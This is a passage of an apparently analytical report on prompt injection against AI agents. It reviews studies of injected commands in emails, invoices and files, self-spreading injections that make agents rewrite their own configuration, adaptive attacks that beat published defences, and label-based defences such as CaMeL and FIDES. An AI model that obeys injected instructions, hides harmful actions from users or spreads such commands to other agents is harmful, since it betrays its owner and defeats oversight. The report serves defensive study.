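Agents arguably amplify attacks because they combine permissions that used to be separate, act faster than people can review their work, leave logs that look normal, and share their weaknesses with every copy of the same model. A sceptic could reply that an attacker with a stolen administrator account can do just as much damage, and that a company can log an agent's actions, restrict it and switch it off more easily than it can control an employee.

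An agent usually doesn't add to the total amount of access. The bookkeeping assistant can draft payments, but its owner can also release them, and so could a thief with her passwords. But the thief would have to steal the passwords or trick her, while an email might be enough to control the assistant. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) describes an agent as a bridge between places where strangers can write and systems that were never meant to take instructions from them. Phishing exploits employees in a similar way, but agents give attackers another way in, which may not depend on any person making a mistake.

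An agent can work faster than a deceived employee, but a thief with a stolen account can write a script that works just as fast. Speed is also fairly easy to limit. The owner could cap the number of emails the assistant may send in an hour without affecting its normal work.

Attacks through hijacked agents and stolen accounts are both hard to spot in logs, because the requests carry valid credentials. Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments of agents, describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the labels on a cloud server. An agent meant to fix security problems followed the instructions using only its existing permissions, and conventional monitoring found nothing unusual.

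A well-designed agent could have better logs than an employee. The harness can record the exact text the model received before each tool call, whereas nobody can fully record what a clerk read or heard before sending an email. However, developers have to build this logging in. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's public code in March 2026 and found that it didn't limit access tokens to what each task needed. Its sandbox was off by default, and a compromised agent could overwrite or delete its own logs. OpenClaw is only one product, but it shows that agents don't always have the safeguards the sceptic assumes.

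Agents differ most from employees in how widely they share weaknesses. Wording that controls one copy of a model has a good chance of working on others, whereas an attacker who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next. Different models may also have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that prompt injection succeeded 61 to 72 per cent of the time in systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini, which come from three developers.

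Copies of a model differ in their permissions, system prompts and stored notes, so one attack won't work on all of them. A single change can also fix a flaw for many users at once, as when Microsoft protected all its customers from EchoLeak by changing its own servers. In this respect an agent is more like a popular program than an employee, although prompt injection still has no complete fix.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

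A data theft in August 2025 showed how much damage attackers can do through a single AI integration. Customers of the sales software company Salesloft could connect its AI chat agent, Drift, to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. According to the law firm alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections.

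Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe the theft for Google's threat intelligence group. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have let them into other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might have been affected.

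The attackers stole credentials, as in the Vercel breach, and didn't need to deceive a model. The incident is evidence about an agent's reach, especially the number of people it serves. An attacker who injected a command into one customer's chat agent might have reached only that customer's data, but the stolen tokens gave access to many customers' data.

The Drift breach also tests the sceptic's claim that agents are easy to switch off. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, something no company could do with hundreds of compromised employees. By then the thieves had been copying data for at least ten days. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Larsen and colleagues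 found that the thieves had deleted the jobs they used to run their searches but hadn't affected the underlying logs, so the records needed to investigate survived.

### How an attack spreads between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose the owner's mail agent reads an email with a supplier's new bank details and tells the payment agent, "The supplier has a new account." The outsider's claim now reaches the payment agent as a report from another agent. If the email also gets the mail agent to pass on a command, the payment agent may pass that command to other agents.

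*Prompt Infection* (2024) tested commands that told each agent to copy the commands into its own messages. The commands succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent saw only the messages sent to it than when all agents shared one message history. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes an experiment in which one altered image spread to over a million simulated agents.

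Some researchers think that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting 18 models to install malicious software. The attack worked on 17 models when the user asked them directly, and on 15 when the command was in a document that the agent retrieved. It worked on all 18 when one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had access to a command line, to run the command.

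Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it failed even once in up to 18 attempts, so these results are less alarming than "100 per cent" sounds. Only three models account for the gap between the second and third tests. The second agent's sole job was to carry out the first agent's requests, so it may have obeyed because of its instructions as much as any special trust in other agents. Even so, those three models ran a command from another agent that they had refused when it appeared in a document, which is a problem for anyone relying on the second agent to check the first.

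*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports lower rates from a test system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, averaged across four types of attack. Attacks that manipulated the coordinating agent, which could spread one agent's error to the whole system, succeeded 28 per cent of the time, averaged across three types. Each type used 50 malicious texts.

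Neither figure is a typical success rate, because Paul and Nandy ran each type of attack on three models from 2024 and used only the highest result. They had also revised attack texts that failed in early rounds. Attacks through tool results succeeded more often, at 43 per cent, so this study doesn't suggest that messages between agents are the easiest route for attackers. The paper also misstates the overall success rate with all defences in place as 4.2 per cent, when its own figures average about 3.2 per cent.

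In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack could keep spreading without further help from the attacker. They ran copies of OpenClaw on an isolated machine and had one infected agent try to persuade another to add malicious instructions to its own configuration file. An attack counted as successful only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart, and then passed them on during an ordinary conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63 per cent of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5.

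In tests that followed chains of infection for up to five steps, the average chain lasted between 3.0 and 4.8 steps, depending on how the agents passed on the instructions. Chains were shortest when each agent had to write the instructions out again, because the wording became vaguer with each copy. In 90 further trials, no infected agent removed the instructions during five restarts. Blocking the agents' command line stopped them from carrying out the attacker's task, but they still spread the infection. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely by preventing permanent changes to the configuration file.

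The test made the attack easier in some ways. The researchers set up the first infection themselves, and no people were present to notice agents asking each other to change their configurations. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real use.

Newer models can also spread attacks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gave malicious files to three agents in each group of 30 and let the agents share their work. The attack reached 90 to 100 per cent of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60 to 80 per cent of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Attacks can spread even when agents don't talk to each other. In *CARI* (2026), each coding agent left a malicious instruction in the project's files for the next agent. The chain continued through all five steps with all three models tested.

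How far such an attack would spread outside the laboratory depends heavily on how often agents interact. Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of new infections that each infected agent causes in one round of contact as

R = k × p

where k is the number of other agents it contacts and p is the attack success rate. With five contacts, R is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. In their simulation, 37 to 58 per cent of agents stayed infected even when people cleaned up half the infected agents in every round, because the cleaned agents caught the infection again. With only one contact per round and the average success rate of 63 per cent, the same clean-up rate ended the outbreak. The figure of five contacts is an assumption, and the bookkeeping assistant may have none.

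## How often attacks succeed

How far an attack spreads between agents depends partly on the attack success rate, p, the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted. Even one model has no single value of p. Attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 per cent of attempts in a public competition, but their success rate was 63 per cent in a benchmark that allowed 100 attempts. These figures can both be right because the tests counted different things.

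### What a success rate depends on

Success depends partly on how much the attacker knows. Laboratory testers get more feedback than a dishonest supplier would, and some also know exactly which tool call to aim for.

How testers count attempts also matters. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of its browsing environments, and reported that 1.4 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Each figure in the test is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4 per cent means somewhere between 31 and 45 successes. These could all have come from one environment or been spread across most of them, which would be much worse for users.

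An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the task. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, hid commands in long documents and gave them to the small model Llama-3.1-8B. One combination of well-known tricks worked every time when the model reviewed academic papers, but 25 per cent of the time when it summarised emails. Attacks in the paper-review task also succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection, although attack success rates against it on earlier benchmarks were close to zero. Those benchmarks mostly use short texts, so length may explain the difference, but the tasks differed too.

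The agent's tools also affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat cites figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on how it tested the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

Finally, testers have to decide whether partial success counts. If the bookkeeping assistant sends the supplier list to a stranger and then tells the owner, the attacker has the list, but the owner can warn her suppliers. A test that counts an attack as successful only if the agent hides what it did would record this one as a failure.

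### The public competition

The 0.5 per cent figure comes from a competition that set that stricter requirement. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks.

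In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary job and about to read outside content, part of which the participant could write. In one, a user asked for her urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed this from the user.

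Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts. The rate was 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8 per cent for Kimi K2, 1.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8 per cent), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1 per cent) and coding agents (2.5 per cent).

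The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply also met the criteria in only about half of those. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant for attackers who don't care whether the owner finds out an hour later, which may include someone who wants a copy of the supplier list.

The rates also count every rough first draft of an attack. Dziemian and colleagues later re-ran a selection of the successful attacks, and at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again against the same model. The 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 therefore measures how hard it was to find a working attack, and greatly understates how reliably an attack worked once found.

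The researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Using a model that an attacker has never practised on therefore gives a firm little protection if the attacker has already succeeded against a more resistant one. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

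Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the exact tool call they need. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker could beat the participants' average. The rates are also limited to a single turn, in which the agent could make several tool calls but the attacker couldn't follow up. Outside the test, a dishonest supplier can send a second email that builds on the first.

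### From one attempt to many

With the competition's rate for Opus 4.5 (p = 0.005), the earlier formula for at least one success in n independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

An attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of success, and one with 1,000 would almost certainly succeed.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 against a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports similar results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate for one attempt.

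| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that an attack works 5 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average rate is 0.5 per cent, as before. But 200 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario now succeed only about 10 per cent of the time, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a scenario where nothing works. More generally, if p varies between scenarios and has the average p̄, then

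average of [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

and the two sides are equal, for more than one attempt, only if p is the same everywhere. The competition results fit this explanation. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and in the other 24 they never did.

The formula does not account for attackers getting better as they learn. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, but successes against several models jumped when participants found a reusable strategy.

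The calculation changes again if an attacker makes one attempt on each of many targets. If a criminal sends the same email to 1,000 firms, and it has a 0.5 per cent chance of working on each, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the firms all use the same assistant, the outcomes will tend to be correlated, so the email might fail everywhere or work on hundreds of firms at once.

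### Whether more capable models resist better

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on whole jobs, such as debugging a program or setting up a server, whereas the agents in the competition were already partway through theirs. Each agent worked on an isolated machine through a command line. The researchers combined 40 jobs with 56 attacks, which they hid in places such as file names, settings files and the output of other programs. The attackers' goals included stealing keys, creating administrator accounts and corrupting files.

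One study recorded 41,824 attack runs with 19 models, and 26,220 of those runs had no added defence. The average success rate across models in the undefended runs was 19.6 per cent when a language model judged each run, and 15.4 per cent when software checked for physical evidence, such as a changed file. People who checked a sample of runs found that the language model tended to miss hijacked agents, so the 19.6 per cent figure may be too low.

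More capable models were not consistently safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, which is only a weak tendency for higher-scoring models to be more resistant. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs, but against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in only 8.4 per cent. GPT-5 often treated the injected command as a necessary step in the job, carried it out and then went on with the user's work. It completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have seen nothing wrong.

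Low ability didn't protect Llama-3.2-3B, which completed few tasks but still had a 29.9 per cent attack success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The correlation in the competition was similarly weak, at −0.31, and could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, and the INFUSE results are consistent with that.

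An attack's success also depends on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple test harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 (22 per cent) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second run even in the same harness, since re-runs in the competition showed that a successful attack doesn't always succeed again. The success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 also differed between set-ups, at 1.3 per cent in the competition and 8.4 per cent in INFUSE.

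To compare defences, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. With no defence, the average success rate on this selection was 58.2 per cent, about three times the overall average. Adding a warning about injected commands to the agent's instructions lowered it to 14.3 per cent, but the attackers had no chance to rewrite their text in response to the warning.

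### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises their approach to get past a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

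In all the automated attacks, a program writes candidate texts, tests them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. Against one defended model, Meta-SecAlign, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while this kind of search succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call again. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one who knew how it worked.

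Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants between them succeeded in every scenario. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is sound. They say that such testing can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that a dishonest supplier would lack, including large amounts of computing power and, for some defences, the detector's own confidence scores. The tests were meant to show whether a defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. A 90 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten real attackers would get through.

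*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, studied a more limited attacker, who can see only how often an injection works. The attacker has only six rounds. In each, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they might have failed and writes a new one. The table shows results for three of the ten defences tested, all of which filter incoming text, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

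| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack. The success rate of adaptive attacks against it depended heavily on the model used with it, and was only 4.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger attacker and got past PIGuard 71 per cent of the time. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agents needed, and lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

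A defence can also look effective because the model already resists the attack. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time, so any defence that Ma and colleagues added would have looked excellent against fixed attacks.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' requests by how much each request left to outside content. For the bookkeeping assistant, "pay £400 to this account" would be fully specified. "Pay the attached invoice" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the account to a document. "Deal with whatever came in this week" specifies none of the three.

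Agents were much easier to hijack when the request left the choice of action open. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on these open requests, and 43.3 and 63.9 per cent of the time on the two more specific kinds. With PIGuard as the defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time on open requests and 17.3 per cent on fully specified ones.

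A filter is designed to detect text that reads like a command to the agent, but if the user has asked the agent to do whatever is on a list, the attacker only has to write something that looks like another item. The forged records discussed earlier succeed for a similar reason. The user could reduce the risk by giving more specific instructions, but she would then have to make more of the decisions she wanted the agent to make for her.

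### The developers' own figures

Anthropic publishes more detailed results than most developers. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 5 and several other models on a Gray Swan benchmark, with up to 15 attempts per attack.

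| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models became more resistant from one version to the next, while OpenAI's barely changed, which again suggests that resistance depends on training and doesn't automatically increase as models become more capable.

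Every model in the table faced the same benchmark, so this is the fairest comparison available between companies. However, Anthropic chose to publish it, and its own models came out best. Gray Swan also shared attacks from its competition with the laboratories whose models those attacks had beaten, so the laboratories may have trained later models on similar ones. The table doesn't rank the companies' current products. It predates Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic introduced two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*.

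Companies' internal tests are even harder to compare. VentureBeat lists results from two of them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent 31.5 per cent of the time before safeguards. OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of task, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour across 129 browsing environments. A company that tests its model harder will publish a worse number, so it would be a mistake to convert OpenAI's score into a success rate of 3.7 per cent and conclude that its model was about eight times safer. According to VentureBeat, Google and Meta gave no such figure in their system cards.

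Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains were in resistance to injection during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, down from 31.5 per cent. The two figures are comparable only if Anthropic used the same safeguards in both tests. As with PIPETTE's result on 40 tasks, zero successes don't prove immunity. An attacker who could break 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios would break none of a random 129 about one time in 20. The result also covers only the attacker that Anthropic built, which may miss attacks that 500 people in a contest would find.

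### Attacks on the open web

All these rates start from the assumption that someone is attacking. For an agent in ordinary use, the expected number of successful attacks is

n × q × p

where n is the number of outside items the agent reads, q is the share of them that contain an attack, and p is the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate is a serious risk when agents read thousands of items a day. That depends on q, which laboratory tests don't measure. If one web page in 10,000 contained an attack and 0.5 per cent of attacks worked, an agent would have to read two million pages, on average, for one attack to succeed.

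Google has published some evidence about q. It scanned web pages for injected commands and found that the number of malicious ones rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It found no sophisticated campaigns. The increase is relative to an earlier level, so malicious commands could still be very rare.

A web scan would also miss many of the attacks described in this report. It doesn't cover emails, calendar invitations or shared files, and a website that shows agents and people different pages could hide its commands from the scanner too. A criminal who wants one firm's money has no reason to put the attack on a public page. For the bookkeeping assistant, q depends mostly on how many dishonest people email the firm, and it could rise sharply from almost zero in the week that one of them learns which assistant the firm uses.

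## Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement

An attack success rate measures how often a model's judgement fails. Some defences take that failure for granted and limit what can follow from it. The model may propose any action, but ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, write this decision as a function, here in simplified notation:

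σ(action, parameters, circumstances) → allow or deny

The circumstances include who is logged in and where the data came from. The function must be ordinary code that always returns the same result for the same inputs, every tool call must pass through it, and no language model can take part in the decision. If these conditions hold, instructions in an invoice might lead the model to request a forbidden payment, but the payment won't happen. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "reference monitors" of the 1970s. The function blocks only forbidden actions, and Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a permitted action can still do harm.

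### Planning before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its actions before it reads anything that outsiders wrote. When the owner asks for this week's invoices, the bookkeeping assistant could write this plan:

1. Find the invoices that arrived since Monday.
2. For each one, look up the supplier's account in the supplier file.
3. Draft a payment for the amount on the invoice.
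4. Tell the owner which payments are ready.

A hidden line asking for the supplier list can't get it sent, because the plan is already fixed and has no step that sends anything to a supplier. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity. The plan fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't protect the values that pass through it, so the amount in step 3 is still whatever the supplier wrote.

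The assistant can't plan some tasks this way. If the owner asks it to deal with new mail, the right actions depend on what the mail says. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. They put 5 per cent of the office tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark in this group.

### Separating the reader from the tools

A model that has written a safe plan still has to read the invoices to fill in the amounts. If the harness then lets the same model revise the plan, a command hidden in an invoice can influence the revision. The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this by giving untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools. A separate, privileged model can call tools but never reads that text.

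The harness passes information between the models by name. The privileged model asks for the amount on the seventh invoice and gets back a name such as "amount_7", which it can put into a payment request without receiving the figure. Because the privileged model has read nothing from outside, the harness can safely call it again halfway through the task.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The quarantined model writes the summary, and instructions hidden in one of the emails might cause it to leave the summary blank. But those instructions can't change who receives the summary, because the privileged model took the recipient from the user's request.

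Banning the model that reads untrusted text from calling tools can be stricter than necessary. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design called ELBA that lets this model call tools, but uses labels on the data to restrict the calls it can make afterwards. Information-flow control is based on such labels.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that combines all three ideas. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and the quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. The paper calls these tags capabilities, but they record a value's history, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to something.

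According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection of the kinds it was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL's strict version lost far more tasks in tests by Choi and colleagues. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also lost the most tasks on four of the five models they tested.

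CaMeL can also leak information through its choice of actions. If the assistant emails a customer only when the firm's bank balance is low, the email reveals something about the balance even if it contains no figures. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, one of them through errors that an attacker can trigger.

### How FIDES uses labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, shows in more detail how labels work. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

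T ⊔ U = U

{owner, clerk, supplier} ⊔ {owner, clerk, customer} = {owner, clerk}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the combination. If either input is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result.

The software checks two main rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it comes from trusted data. Information may go out only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

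An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under these rules, because reading an invoice makes its context untrusted and it can then make no payments. FIDES therefore hides any tool result that would change the context's label and shows the model only a variable name, as in the dual-model design. The model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text or, if necessary, read the text directly and become subject to the resulting restrictions.

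Another option limits the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no when the question is whether an email asks for a meeting. One bit is too little to carry a command, so a policy might let the agent act on it, while a free-text answer would stay untrusted. Costa and colleagues did not test this option because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

For confidentiality, they prove a property called explicit secrecy:

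if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two states of the firm's data that look the same to an outsider, and g is the combined effect of the agent's tool calls. The two states must still look the same after the calls, so the calls can't have copied a secret to a place outsiders can see. The outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent made. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the guarantee for ignoring this and argues that such leaks can be efficient. Costa and colleagues reply that a stronger guarantee would in effect forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. Another option is to measure how much a flow reveals, not just whether it reveals anything, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls quantitative information-flow control.

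In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks switched off, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers judged that none were real, for example because the software had blocked the action.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The first three columns of results are for GPT-4o.

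| Tasks | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks, on o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

The more capable o1 model helped a great deal with travel tasks, where GPT-4o had struggled to use the variables correctly, but little with banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. About 56 per cent of the banking tasks don't depend on data in this way, which matches the share that FIDES completed with o1. A better model would probably complete few more of them unless someone relaxed the policy.

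*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a more permissive rule, similar to the lethal trifecta. Its system, FORGE, lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the context. All five attacks failed against the agent using FORGE, but all five succeeded against an agent with only a warning in its prompt. Both agents could still send a harmless email. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

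### A policy for the bookkeeping assistant

The policy that Costa and colleagues tested for sending money wouldn't be strict enough for the firm. It checks that the decision to pay comes from trusted data, but ignores where the payment's details come from. An account number from an invoice could pass through in a variable. The firm needs a rule for each detail, such as these:

| Action or detail | Permitted source |
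|---|---|
| Decision to draft a payment | The owner's request |
| Payee | A choice among suppliers already on file |
| Account number | The supplier file |
| Amount | The invoice, as a number below a limit |
| Payment reference | The invoice, as a short text |
| Recipient of an email | The owner's request or the supplier file |
| Content of an email | Data that the recipient may already read |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | The owner |

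Suppose a dishonest supplier is owed £1,400. His invoice asks for £4,100, gives a new account number and contains a hidden request for the supplier list. The owner asks the assistant to process the week's invoices, and the following happens:

1. The privileged model plans the payments from her request. Because she asked for invoices to be paid, the decision counts as trusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice. Even if it believes the hidden request, it has no email tool and no copy of the supplier list.
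3. It picks the supplier's name from those on file. An invoice from an unknown company would stop here and go to the owner.
4. The software takes the account number from the supplier file and ignores the one on the invoice.
5. It accepts £4,100, because the policy allows an invoice to set the amount and the figure is below the limit.
6. It refuses to update the supplier file and tells the owner that the invoice gives a different account.

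The policy has protected the supplier list and the bank details, but the assistant has still drafted a payment that is £2,700 too high. A tighter limit would reduce the loss. The software could also compare the invoice with the original order, if the firm keeps reliable order records. Otherwise the owner has to notice the mistake when she releases the payment.

The forged email from the firm's director would be less effective. Ordinary software reads the real sender's address from the mail record before any model is involved, so the forged record stays in the untrusted body of the message. If the harness used the quarantined model to identify the invoice's sender, the model might return the director's name, but that answer would be untrusted and couldn't satisfy the owner's rule.

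Labels record only where a value came from, so the policy would still trust a false account number already in the supplier file. Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust everything the user types, so if the owner pasted a supplier's message into her request, the supplier's words would count as hers. They also warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so untrusted data would pass as trusted if a developer forgot to label it.

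These rules also do not protect the owner from misleading text. An invoice could cause the assistant to report that a supplier had already confirmed the higher price. CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. FIDES also lets them through, although a product could use its labels to mark the text as untrusted.

### Agents that click

Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The request "draft a payment to this account" has a clear meaning, but "click at this position" might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The agent also normally looks at the screen before every action, whereas CaMeL's privileged model must never see it.

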